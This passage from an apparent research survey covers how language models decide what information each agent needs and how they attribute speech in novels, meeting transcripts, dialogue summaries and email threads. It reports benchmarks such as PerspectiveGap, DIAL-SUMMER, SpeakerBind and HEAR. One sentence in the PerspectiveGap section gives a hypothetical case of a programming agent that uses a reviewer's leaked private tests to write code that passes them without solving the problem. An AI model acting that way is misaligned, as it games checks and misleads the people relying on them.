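Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared knowing and acting more directly in *PerspectiveGap*. They asked models to set up a team of AI agents and decide what information each one should receive. Each of the 110 scenarios describes 2–6 roles and 7–13 pieces of information. In one, a theorist analyses a mathematical problem and a reviewer criticises the analysis. Only the reviewer should receive the instructions for judging the work. Every scenario also includes a distractor, such as a tip on writing good prompts, which may help the model with its own task but is useless to the agents.

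In one version of the task, the model lists which pieces of information each role needs. In the other, it writes the instructions for each role. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

The 33 commercial models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, and the next best, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 42.7%. Some models did much better on one version than the other:

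| Model | Listing what each role needs | Writing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% |

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of a model that often identified what a role needed but failed to apply this when writing. It gave the distractor to an average of about 0.5 roles per scenario when listing and about 1.7 when writing. But only 19 of the 33 models did better at listing; the other 14 did better at writing. The averages across all models were close, at 18.6% for listing and 15.8% for writing.

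Some of the difference may come from the scoring. In the listing task, every wrong item counts as an error. For the written instructions, a program searches for distinctive phrases from each piece of information. It may miss a brief mention of something a role should not have, or count something the role needs as missing when the instructions paraphrase it well. The program's results matched human labels in 712 of 716 checks, but those labels recorded only whether a piece of information was present, not whether the instructions were good.

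Most models had trouble with both tasks. When listing, they gave roles an average of 2.2 unnecessary pieces of information per scenario. Some of these errors could do damage. For example, a programming agent that receives the private tests meant for its reviewer can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. Models also failed to give shared background information to between 12% and 45% of the roles that needed it, depending on the type of team.

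Sun and colleagues also told three smaller models to write down what each agent needed, and why, before writing the instructions. None passed more often, and two leaked the distractor more. Their pass rates were already below 3%, so this was a weak test of whether planning helps. The result still differs from that of YS and colleagues, whose agents behaved better when they kept notes on what their coworkers knew.

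The two studies also measure different things, since PerspectiveGap is about what an agent will need for its job and FANToM is about what a person has already heard. Researchers could test more directly whether models act on what they know by basing both tasks on the same conversation. For example, they could ask a model whether Kailey knows the breed of Linda's dog, then have it write Kailey a message about the dog and check whether the model writes as if she does.

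## Identifying who speaks in novels

FANToM labels every line of its conversations with the speaker, so a model only has to work out who heard it. Novels can go a page or more without naming the speaker, and readers have to infer who is talking from the surrounding text. The author nearly always had one speaker in mind, though, so careful readers can usually agree on the answer. This makes novels a hard test of quotation attribution that researchers can still score with some confidence.

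*The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) introduced what was then by far the largest set of quotations from English fiction labeled by speaker. The first release covers 35,978 quotations from 22 novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Sun Also Rises*. Two literature students annotated each novel separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They labeled each quotation's speaker and its addressees, meaning everyone the speaker seems to believe can hear. The addressee labels could help researchers test what characters know, but the studies below score only the speaker labels.

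### Explicit, anaphoric and implicit quotations

The corpus has three types of quotation, which differ in how the narrator introduces the speaker. These examples are all from *Pride and Prejudice*:

| Type | How the narrator introduces the speaker | Example | Speaker | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | By name | "You must not be too severe upon yourself," replied Elizabeth | Elizabeth Bennet | 33% |
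| Anaphoric | By a pronoun or description | he soon afterwards added: "How long did you say he was at Rosings?" | George Wickham | 29% |
| Implicit | Not at all | "But not before they went to Brighton?" | Elizabeth Bennet | 37% |

In the anaphoric example, the narrator's "he" is Wickham, and the "he" in Wickham's question is Colonel Fitzwilliam. Descriptions can be harder to resolve than pronouns. The narrator attributes the novel's first line of dialogue to "his lady", and the reader has to infer that she is the wife of Mr. Bennet, the man she is addressing. The name "Mrs. Bennet" does not appear until the second chapter.

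The mix of quotation types varies widely between books. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 84% of quotations are explicit, compared with 12% in Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*. A program that handles only explicit quotations would do much better on *Alice* than on *The Gambler*.

### Four connected tasks

In *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels*, Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues (2023) divided the work into four tasks:

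- finding the characters and the names each one goes by, such as "Lizzy" and "Elizabeth Bennet"
- coreference resolution, which means linking mentions such as "she" and "her husband" to the right character
- finding the quotations
- attributing each quotation to a character

Identifying speakers and resolving references depend on each other. When a character says "my father", a program has to identify the speaker to work out whose father is meant, but identifying the speaker may require resolving other references first.

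The researchers tested BookNLP, a widely used software package for analysing literary texts. It recognised 85% of the characters and identified quotations with 94% accuracy. Quotation marks make quotations fairly easy to identify, although *Measuring Information Propagation in Literary Social Networks* (2020) notes that some novels don't use them. Joyce's *Ulysses*, for example, introduces speech with dashes.

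BookNLP had much more trouble with references. About 95% of the groups of mentions it formed contained no name the researchers could match to a character. The most common error they found was merging people who share a surname, such as George Emerson and his father in *A Room with a View*. The whole package identified the right speaker for only about 40% of quotations. This rose to about 61% when the researchers limited its choices to mentions already linked to a known character.

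### Why taking turns is not enough

If two people are talking and neither speaks twice in a row, a reader who knows who spoke first can work out the rest. A rule-based program from 2017 used this pattern when it had no better clue, attributing a quotation to whoever had spoken two quotations earlier. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, the rule was right for only 52% of the 7,208 implicit quotations it handled. Some of the errors probably came from mistakes in earlier steps, but the rule also fails whenever a third person joins in.

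In this invented scene, Maud, Peter and Ruth have just missed the last train. The narrator adds nothing once they start talking. Suppose a program already has the first two speakers right and uses the rule for the rest:

| Line | Quotation | Speaker according to the rule | Actual speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You promised to check the timetable, Peter. Ruth reminded you twice." | (given) | Maud |
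| 2 | "I did check it. It was last year's." | (given) | Peter |
| 3 | "My sister could drive us." | Maud | Ruth |
| 4 | "She's in Leeds, Ruth. Peter, have you any money?" | Peter | Maud |
| 5 | "Four pounds." | Maud | Peter |
| 6 | "Then we're walking." | Peter | Maud or Ruth |

The rule goes wrong when Ruth joins in, and it stays wrong after that. A reader can do better by using what the characters say. Line 4 shows that the sister in line 3 is Ruth's. The speaker of line 4 addresses both Ruth and Peter, so she must be Maud, and Peter then answers her question about money. Nothing shows whether Maud or Ruth speaks last.

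If no one speaks twice in a row and the first speaker is known, six lines between two people have only one possible order, while three people allow two possible speakers for each later line, or 2⁵ = 32 orders. Names inside the dialogue help only if the program can tell who is being addressed. Line 1 names both Peter and Ruth, but Maud is speaking to Peter. Another rule in the 2017 program looked for a person addressed by name in the previous quotation, and it was right for 46% of the implicit quotations it handled.

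Real meetings present a similar difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) compared how well people and language models predicted who would speak next in recorded meetings. The models did better, even without sound or video, but both struggled when the speaker changed often.

### Had Llama-3 memorised the novels?

Language models improved greatly on these rules. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct passages of up to 4,096 tokens with every quotation numbered, along with a list of the characters and their other names. They then asked it to attribute the quotations in order. Without any training on the corpus, the model correctly attributed an average of 90.6% of quotations per novel across the first 22 novels, compared with 78.5%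 for an improved version of BookNLP. ChatGPT had scored 71% in an earlier study that gave it one quotation at a time.

Llama-3-8B might have memorized some of the answers, because many of these novels are widely available online and the annotations had been public since July 2022, eight months before the model's training data cutoff. Michel and colleagues therefore tested it on six novels added to the corpus in June 2023, after the cutoff. It scored 88.5%, so its performance did not depend on having seen the annotations. However, the six novels include *Oliver Twist* and *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose text could still have been in the training data.

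The researchers then annotated a novel published after the cutoff. Llama-3-8B attributed 97.9% of its quotations correctly, and the larger Llama-3-70B made only three errors in 1,442. This is good evidence that the models can identify speakers in a book they have not seen. But the improved BookNLP scored 98.5% on the same novel, so the book must have been unusually easy, and the result is weak evidence of how well the models would handle a difficult new one.

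Another test measured memory more directly. The researchers changed "Captain Wentworth" to "Captain Stone" in a passage from *Persuasion* and asked the model who was speaking. They told it the title and author, and that it had seen the book in training. Answering "Wentworth" would suggest that the model was relying on memory, while "Stone" would show that it had used the passage. Across the *Persuasion* passages they tested, the model gave the original name 11% of the time and the replacement 62% of the time.

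Across novels, attribution accuracy was barely correlated with how often the model remembered the original names (0.09). It was more closely correlated with how often the model used the replacement name (0.52). Memory correlated modestly with accuracy on explicit quotations (0.34), so it may have helped a little, but it does not explain the overall improvement.

### Scoring quotations separately or together

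Llama-3-8B took between ten minutes and an hour to process a novel, which is too slow for someone studying thousands of books. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) presents a faster method using ModernBERT, an encoder. An encoder is a transformer that produces vectors for a text instead of continuing it. Each token's vector can depend on later words as well as earlier ones, so the vector for "My sister could drive us" could reflect the reply, "She's in Leeds, Ruth."

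BookNLP first finds the mentions of characters in a passage, such as "Ruth" and "she", and groups those that seem to refer to the same person. ModernBERT then produces a vector for every token. The system represents each quotation by joining the vectors for its first and last tokens, and does the same for each mention. A small neural network, ψ, gives every pair of a quotation *q* and a mention *m* a score:

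*s*(*q*, *m*) = ψ([*h*q | *h*m])

Here *h*q and *h*m are the vectors for the quotation and the mention, and the vertical bar means that the system joins them end to end. The mention with the highest score determines the speaker. During training, the system adjusts its parameters to reduce this loss:

*L*(*q*) = log Σ(all mentions) exp *s*(*q*, *m*) − log Σ(correct mentions) exp *s*(*q*, *m*)

Suppose Ruth is speaking and the scores are 2 for "Ruth", 0 for a "she" that refers to her and 1 for "Peter". The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. The two correct mentions account for 8.39 of that, or about 76%, so the loss, the negative log of that share, is about 0.28. A higher score for any mention of the right person reduces the loss, so the system does not have to choose the pronoun beside the quotation.

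In direct scoring, the usual method, the encoder processes a passage to attribute one quotation and starts again for the next. In joint scoring, it processes the passage once, and the system scores all the quotations in it using the same vectors. The training loss is then the average over the *n* quotations in the passage:

*L*joint = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*q*)

With joint scoring, the system still chooses the highest-scoring mention for each quotation separately, so the answer for one line does not depend directly on the answers for the others. Joint scoring changes the training, which has to find one set of vectors that works for every quotation in the passage.

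The researchers trained on some of the 22 novels and tested on the others, rotating the books so that each was in a test set once. The two scoring methods in this table used the same passages of 2,000 tokens:

| System | Overall | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| ModernBERT, direct scoring | 92.6% | 98.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| ModernBERT, joint scoring | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% |

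(Llama's overall score is slightly lower than in the 2024 study because the researchers averaged it over the test sets instead of over individual novels.)

Joint scoring helped most with anaphoric quotations, but it still attributed about one in nine implicit quotations to the wrong speaker. The comparison with Llama-3-8B favours the newer systems because only they were trained on other novels from the corpus.

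Longer passages also helped, raising overall accuracy with joint scoring from 92.7% at 500 tokens to 94.5% at 2,000. Letting the system choose pronouns and descriptions as well as names made a bigger difference, raising its score from 85.0% to 93.5% with 1,000-token passages.

Joint scoring took less than half a second per novel, compared with 400–2,800 seconds for Llama-3-8B. This excludes the time BookNLP needs to find the mentions. The system can't answer correctly when BookNLP finds no mention of the speaker in the passage, which happened for 2% of quotations even in 2,000-token passages.

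All these systems had the correct list of characters, which someone analysing a new book would not have. So Michel and colleagues also tested their method without the list, on the opening passages of other novels. They measured how well each system grouped quotations by speaker, on a scale from 0 to 100. BookNLP got 68.1, direct scoring got 72.6 and joint scoring got 77.5. Giving the joint system perfect information about references raised its score only to 81.3, so it also made other kinds of error.

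Newer language models may do considerably better. *PromptTTSD* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the text of novels to label the voices in audiobooks. On 100 stretches of dialogue, GPT-5 assigned 0.29% of words to the wrong speaker and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned 0.62%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the audiobooks were mostly Chinese and the study did not separate the types of quotation. Counting words also gives little weight to short replies such as "Four pounds", which often contain few clues to the speaker.

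### Keeping track of distant references

To find out why joint scoring helped, Michel and colleagues compared the vectors from three versions of ModernBERT on novels that the trained versions had not seen. One version was trained with joint scoring, one was trained with direct scoring, and the third was the original model, with no training in attribution.

They wanted to know whether the vectors could link two mentions of the same person that were far apart, such as "Maud" and a "she" 250 tokens later. This is the long-range reference signal. The researchers compared each mention with the nearest earlier mention of the same character, and with mentions of other characters at a similar distance. They measured how alike two vectors were by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then calculated how clearly the two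 kinds of pair differed:

*d* = (mean similarity for the same character − mean similarity for different characters) / standard deviation

For example, means of 0.6 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 give *d* = 2. A value near zero would mean the similarities do not distinguish one character from another.

The original ModernBERT could already make this distinction, and did so more clearly as the distance between mentions grew. Training with direct scoring sharpened the distinction between nearby mentions but weakened it between distant ones, where the vectors for different characters became more alike. Joint scoring preserved more of the distinction between distant mentions.

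However, the original model's vectors did not connect quotations with their speakers. Both kinds of training created that connection, which weakened less over distance with joint scoring. The researchers then grouped quotations by type, scoring method and distance from the mention the system chose. Attributions were more accurate in groups whose vectors separated the true speaker more clearly from other characters, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.8 for anaphoric quotations and 0.67 for implicit ones. It was not significant for explicit quotations, which the systems nearly always attributed correctly.

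Michel and colleagues conclude that joint scoring works better because it preserves the original model's ability to link distant mentions. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The correlation with accuracy is for links between quotations and mentions, which the original model lacked and which training rewards directly. They also didn't swap or delete the long-range signal to see whether accuracy changed, as researchers have done in experiments on binding. A difference in batch size could also have contributed, since each training step covered 32 quotations with direct scoring but 16 whole passages with joint scoring.

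### What novels and chats each provide

A novel's narrator can say who has entered the room and how someone speaks. According to *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), earlier research found that phrases such as "he whispered softly" can help readers identify characters. Group chats have no narrator to provide these cues, and a message might answer one from ten lines earlier.

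A chat labels each message with the sender's name and the time, and often shows which message someone is replying to. A program can usually identify the sender by reading the label. Working out who said what inside the message is harder, as when Lena's email quotes Priya's request. The novel corpus covers only direct speech, so an accuracy of 94.5% is weak evidence of how well a model would attribute a reported request such as "Priya needs it by Friday".

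The labels in a meeting transcript can be wrong, because software often assigns them by comparing voices. On the audiobook dialogue that Yang and colleagues used, a commercial program of this kind assigned 8.7% of words to the wrong speaker, about 30 times the error rate of GPT-5 working from the text. But GPT-5 could use the novels' narration, while a model correcting a meeting transcript's labels would have only what the participants said.

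## Summaries and meeting transcripts that credit the wrong speaker

Suppose George tells a meeting, "I'll send the invoice on Monday," and a model writes in its summary that Hana will send it. If the transcription software mistook George's voice for Hana's and put her name beside the line, the mistake is a label error, and the model summarized the transcript correctly. If the transcript had George's name there and the model credited Hana anyway, the mistake is a reading error.

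Comparing the summary with the transcript exposes the model's reading errors, but a wrong speaker label in the transcript shows up only if someone goes back to the recording or remembers the meeting. A better language model should make fewer reading errors, but it may still repeat the wrong label.

### Reading errors in summaries

Language models made errors reading conversations before today's assistants existed. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had people check summaries of 150 written chats in which every message named its sender. Four systems built on BART, an older language model, wrote the summaries. Depending on the system, 36% to 50% of the summaries contained a factual error, and one of the two most common kinds was a wrong subject or object, such as saying the wrong person did something. In one chat, Freddie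 asks when Nanna is coming to visit, and Winnie, who is Nanna, replies that "Nanna has broken her leg". One system reported that Winnie's Nanna had broken her leg. A version of BART designed to resolve such references made more factual errors overall than the ordinary version.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) found inconsistencies in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries, a lower rate than for the older systems. When BART's summaries were wrong about who or what was meant, 95% of the errors were mistakes about what a pronoun or noun referred to, and only 5% credited a statement or piece of information to the wrong source. For GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, wrong-source errors made up 58% of this category. These percentages are shares of one category of error, so they don't show how often each model credited the wrong source overall.

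In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier lists of summary errors relied too much on research on news articles, which have no speakers taking turns. Their list has ten types of error. To illustrate them, suppose Farah asks, "Can you book a small room for Monday?" and George answers, "Yes. The large room has a broken projector."

| Type of error | What a faulty summary might do |
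|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Say that George mentioned the projector and Farah then asked for a room |
| Missed turn | Leave out George's answer |
| Speaker misattribution | Say that George asked Farah to book a room |
| Speaker identity bias | Call Farah "she", although nothing in the exchange gives her gender |
| Viewpoint distortion | State as fact that the large room has a broken projector |
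| Wrong linking | Say that, according to George, the small room has a broken projector |
| Changed meaning | Say that Farah asked for a room on Tuesday |
| Extrinsic conversation | Say that George offered to repair the projector |
| Extrinsic context | Explain that Farah wanted a small room to save money |
| Missed conversation | Leave out "Monday" |

Ramnath and colleagues define speaker misattribution as swapping the speakers or referring to the wrong one. Viewpoint distortion also obscures who spoke, but by omitting the speaker's name. They consider the omission acceptable in a casual chat but a problem in, for example, a bank's record of a conversation with a client.

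To find out how often these errors occur, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct summarise 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two in-house annotators checked each summary for each type of error, marked the faulty sentences and explained their decisions. The researchers settled disagreements and discarded eight poor-quality items, which left 192.

About 21% of the summaries contained a viewpoint distortion and 30% missed a turn. Most other types of error, apart from omitted details, appeared in roughly 15–30% of summaries. Speaker misattribution affected at most 24%, the share with any false statement about the speakers or the order of their turns. It was usually confined to one sentence, most often in the middle of the summary.

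These were all reading errors, since every turn was correctly labeled "Human" or "Assistant". The conversations were also very simple, with two speakers taking turns for at most 20 turns. The study did not include ten-person meetings, where there are many more wrong names to choose from.

### Can another model catch the error?

Companies often use one language model to check another's output. Ramnath and colleagues gave four models the conversations, the summaries, a definition of each error and some worked examples, and asked them to judge every sentence. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model flags a summary that has the error and how often it passes one that does not. A model that guessed would score 50%.

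| Model | Speaker misattribution | Viewpoint distortion | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 56.8% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 69.7% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 58.7% | 57.4% | 47.8% |

Speaker misattribution was one of the easier errors to detect, but 73% is less useful than it sounds. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries credit the wrong speaker and the checker is right 73% of the time on both faulty and good summaries. It will flag about 15 of the 20 faulty summaries and miss the other five. It will also flag about 22 of the 80 good ones, so most of its warnings will be false. Newer models may do better, and so may these models with more carefully written prompts, which the researchers did not explore at length.

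### What was said and who said it

Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *M3-SLU*, compared the two abilities directly, using recordings of dinner parties, business meetings, two-person conversations and scenes from the television series *Friends*. The recordings are about one to three and a half minutes long. GPT-4o wrote questions from the original transcripts, and 12,873 questions remained after people checked them.

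Of these questions, 4,926 require a short phrase as the answer, such as an object or place that someone mentioned. The other 7,947 are true-or-false questions about whether the person who said or did one thing also said or did another. Guessing would get about 50% of these right.

The researchers gave some models an accurate transcript with correct speaker labels, others a software-generated transcript, and a third group the recording itself.

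| What the model received | Model | Short-phrase questions | Same-speaker questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words and labels | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| Correct words and labels | Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 54.1% |
| Automatic transcript (open software) | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| Automatic transcript (AssemblyAI) | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 54.5% |
| Automatic transcript (open software) | Mistral 24B | 80.7% | 65.4% |
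| Recording | Qwen3-Omni 30B | 77.6% | 57.6% |

The top row gives the clearest evidence of reading errors. Llama was given the right words beside the right names, so bad labels cannot explain its mistakes. It could nearly always identify what someone had mentioned, but it did little better than guessing on whether two statements came from the same person.

Llama's fall from 95.8% to 78.6% when it received an automatic transcript is harder to interpret, because the software both misheard words and confused speakers. On the business meetings, the software's error rate, counting both kinds of mistake, was 38%. On the same-speaker questions, Llama was already so close to guessing that worse labels could not lower its score much, so the small drop from 57.9% to 56.2% doesn't show that labels hardly matter.

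Kwon and colleagues conclude that current models are largely incapable of reasoning about who said what. This is too broad because the text models they tested had at most 24 billion parameters, and the largest scored highest on the same-speaker questions even with imperfect labels. The researchers also report no human score, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty lies in the questions.

### What an unlabelled transcript gives away

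As with implicit quotations in novels, the words alone sometimes show who is speaking. A reply to "Thanks, George" probably comes from George.

Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026), in *VOICES AS HANDLES*, tested how much such clues reveal. They took 20 dialogues from each of six collections, most of them meeting recordings, and removed the speaker labels but kept the breaks between turns. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many people were taking part in each dialogue. Its answer was exactly right for about 34% of the 120 dialogues and off by at most one for 72%.

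The researchers acknowledge that counting participants differs from attributing speech. Some correct counts may also reflect a sensible default guess, since meetings in AMI, one of the collections, usually have four participants. NSF-QA, an existing set of questions about meetings, gives a better measure of the problem. The open model Qwen3.5-9B answered 84.4% of these questions correctly with the right speaker labels and 81.8% with no labels. A system could therefore score well on NSF-QA while ignoring who spoke, then fail in a meeting where any participant could have made the remark in question.

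Xu and colleagues built the SpeakerBind benchmark to remove most of these clues. Between two and ten people talk separately to the same assistant, and the researchers interleave the sessions into one history, which averages roughly 140–190 turns. Several people discuss the same subject but give different facts. For example, one practises pottery and cooking while others mention different hobbies, so the answer to "What hobbies did I practice?" depends on who asks. Others among the 6,000 questions ask how someone's availability changed over time, or what someone did about a goal they had mentioned earlier.

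The researchers also tried replacing the names with what they call Speaker Handles. A voice-recognition network turns each utterance into a vector, and a small trained network converts this into a form that the language model can read in place of a name. The language model itself stays unchanged and has to notice when two handles come from the same voice. The table shows the results on three benchmarks, all with Qwen3.5-9B:

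| What the model received with the words | SpeakerBind | NSF-QA | M3-SLU, same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct speaker labels | 71.9% | 84.4% | 65.3% |
| Labels from software that groups similar voices | 70.0% | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| Speaker Handles | 70.4% | 83.7% | 66.4% |
| Nothing about the speakers | 24.2% | 81.8% | 53.4% |
| Handles that assign the relevant turns to other speakers | 3.0% | 66.8% | 51.4% |

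The words were the same in every row, so these comparisons separate label errors from mishearing, which M3-SLU's own results do not. Automatic labels lowered accuracy by two percentage points on SpeakerBind and by five on the real conversations in M3-SLU. With correct labels, the model still got 28% of SpeakerBind questions wrong, so most of its failures there were reading errors. It did worst at collecting everything one person had said on a subject, where it got 56.9% correct.

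The last row shows the result when labels are wrong exactly where it matters. A model that followed the altered handles perfectly would score zero, because it would always report someone else's facts. The actual score of 3.0% means the model relied on the handles. On NSF-QA, wrong handles lowered the score much more than having no speaker information, which suggests that a transcript with unreliable labels can be worse than one with none.

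### Guessing the speaker from the words

Some models answer questions about audio directly, without a separate transcript. Instead of reading speaker labels, they have to tell the voices apart, and mistakes in doing so correspond to label errors. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such models with 2,395 multiple-choice questions about 887 recordings, most of them from meetings. The recordings last about a minute and a half and have four speakers on average.

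Some questions test only whether a model can tell voices apart, for instance by having it count them. Others ask it to match a voice with a statement. The hardest require it to combine several statements by the same person. For these, the researchers made a second version of each recording.

For example, suppose Aisha says, "I'll write the report," and later, "My train leaves at six." Ben says, "I've booked the hotel." A model is asked what else the person with the train to catch said, and the correct answer is "I'll write the report." In the second version, a voice-cloning program puts the line about the train in Ben's voice. The words and their order don't change, but the correct answer is now "I've booked the hotel." A model that uses only the words will give the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong.

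The swap would prove little if the cloned speech were unconvincing, so Lee and colleagues kept a cloned line only if a speech recogniser transcribed it perfectly and a program judged the voice similar enough to that of the person it imitated. Reviewers then listened to both versions and rejected pairs with audible flaws.

These are the results for questions like the one about the train, where guessing would give 20% on the original recordings and 4% on pairs:

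| Model | Original recording correct | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 59.5% | 8.6% |

Even the best of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the second version right only about half the time when it had answered the first correctly. It could tell the voices apart, since it chose the right voice for a given statement 94.1% of the time, but it seems to have relied on the words over the voice when the two pointed to different people. Qwen3-Omni has a more basic problem, since it matched a statement to the right voice only 26.1% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.

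In ordinary meetings, the words and the voice usually point to the same person, so using both to identify the speaker is sensible. But when someone says something out of character, such as a finance director arguing for more spending, a model that guesses from the words may credit the remark to a colleague.

### Training a model to listen

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of voice swap to train a model. They made 14,180 altered versions of 5,242 recordings and wrote nearly 60,000 questions about the originals and the altered versions. They then trained Qwen3-Omni 30B to write a transcript with tags such as "Speaker 1" before answering. They call the resulting model A2R, for "Attribution-to-Reasoning".

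The training works by trial and error. The model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt receives a reward:

*R* = *R*transcript + λ₁*R*answer + λ₂*R*format

The transcript reward depends on whether the right words appear under the right speaker, whether the number of speakers is correct and whether they speak in the right order. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the answer and the format count. The researchers then compare each attempt with the others on the same question:

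*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the values of *A* are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes attempts like the fourth more likely and attempts like the first less likely.

Average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 35.4% to 67.1%. When the harder questions counted as correct only if both versions were right, it rose from 24.1% to 60.5%. On questions like the one about the train, A2R got both versions right 70.8% of the time, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Gemini had a higher overall average.

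The researchers also trained a model on the same kinds of questions without the voice-swapped recordings. It got both versions of the harder questions right 43% of the time, compared with 60% for the full method. So the swaps helped with the problem they were designed for, though the comparison comes from a single training run.

The improvement carried over to other tests. In one, two people state their preferences, and then one of them asks something like "What is my favorite city?" Only the voice shows who "my" refers to. Guessing between the two speakers would give 50%, the original model scored 61.3%, and A2R scored 97.7%. The model trained without the swaps reached 95.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on them. A harder test is based on a game in which players describe a secret word, but one player has a different word. Accuracy on that test rose from 29.2% to 48.2%.

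Most of the voices in these tests were at least partly synthetic, so A2R might have learned to recognise quirks of cloned speech. To check, the researchers had five people record 100 of the conversations. A2R still did better than the original model, scoring 98% on the questions about preferences compared with 50%. It did slightly worse than the original on general tests of spoken conversation, and it is slower because it writes a transcript before answering.

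### Crediting a request to the wrong recipient

A summary can name the right speaker and still assign the task to the wrong person. If Farah looks at George and says, "Could you send the floor plan by Friday?", a correct transcript shows that Farah said it but not whom she was looking at. A model that then writes "Farah asked Hana for the floor plan" has misidentified the addressee, even though the transcript's labels and the speaker named in the summary are correct.

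*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* tested models on 4,051 utterances from ten four-person AMI meetings. Given the correct speaker and words, the models had to say whether each utterance was addressed to a particular participant, the group or nobody in particular. About 31% were addressed to one person, 48% to the group and 22% to nobody in particular, so a model that always answered "the group" would be right nearly half the time.

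Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received sound and video, did better than models that had only text but worse than the human volunteers. The volunteers judged only two of the meetings and were not native English speakers, so the gap between models and fluent listeners may be larger than the study found.

Even careful annotators often disagree about who is being addressed. The annotators of the AMI meetings could consult the whole conversation, yet their agreement was only 0.45–0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Some requests may have no single correct recipient, such as when Farah asks everyone in the room for a floor plan and hopes someone will volunteer.

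A program that summarises a finished meeting can use later utterances to interpret earlier ones, unlike the models in this study, which saw only what had happened up to each utterance. If George answers Farah's request with "I'll send it tonight," the summary can record that he took on the task, even if it remains unclear whom Farah was asking.

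## Email threads and workplace group channels

A meeting transcript may misidentify a speaker, and it often leaves out whom the speaker was addressing. An email lists its author and recipients at the top, but those names apply to the message as a whole, and one message can contain the words of several people.

### What an email records

The From field names the author. The To field lists the people the author is writing to, and the Cc field lists others who should have a copy. People in the Bcc field also receive the message, but the other recipients can't see their names.

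Every message also has its own identifier. When someone replies, the mail program copies the earlier message's identifier into a field called In-Reply-To, which mail programs use to arrange messages into threads. The field shows which message a reply answers, but not which sentence. If Priya had asked for both the Q3 budget and a meeting, a reply that said only "Yes, on Thursday" could be about either.

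The body of an email has much less structure. Many mail programs copy the earlier message below a reply and introduce it with a line such as "Priya wrote:", or put a ">" in front of each quoted line. The formats differ between programs, and people can shorten a quotation, change it or type their answers between its lines. Signatures, the blocks with a name and job title below a message, help readers see where one person's words end. But quotations often include signatures, so a long thread may contain a dozen of them.

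When someone forwards an email, the mail program creates a new message with the forwarder's name in the From field. The original From, To and Cc fields usually survive only as text in the body, so software that reads only the new message's fields will miss the original sender and recipients.

### A request that passes through several people

Suppose the thread about the Q3 budget continues. Priya has asked Tom and Lena for the budget, Tom has told only Lena about a 10% cut, and Lena has asked Omar to send the budget to Priya. Omar now forwards Lena's message to Nadia, in the finance department, and copies in Tom. This fourth message contains three requests:

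| Text in message 4 | Who wrote it | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|
| "Nadia, can you deal with this? I'm away until Monday." | Omar | Nadia |
| "Omar, can you send it? Priya needs it by Friday." | Lena | Omar |
| "Please send me the Q3 budget." | Priya | Tom and Lena |

An accurate summary for Nadia would say that Priya wants the Q3 budget, that Lena says Priya needs it by Friday, and that Omar has asked Nadia to take over from him.

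A program that attributes the whole message to the forwarder would report that Omar wants the budget. Nadia's assistant might then send the budget to Omar, who is away until Monday, and Priya would miss her deadline.

A model could also give too much weight to the person quoted. Priya's request is the only one that names the budget, so the model might report that Priya asked Nadia for it. Priya has never written to Nadia and may not know that she is involved. The model could make the same mistake with the Friday deadline and attribute it to Priya, although only Lena has mentioned it.

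Suppose Nadia then replies, "I'll do it tomorrow," and her email client quotes all the earlier messages below her reply. A program that attributes all the text to the latest sender would report that Nadia asked for the budget, when she actually agreed to send it. A rule that always chooses the same layer of the thread can't get all three requests right.

### Who could have read what

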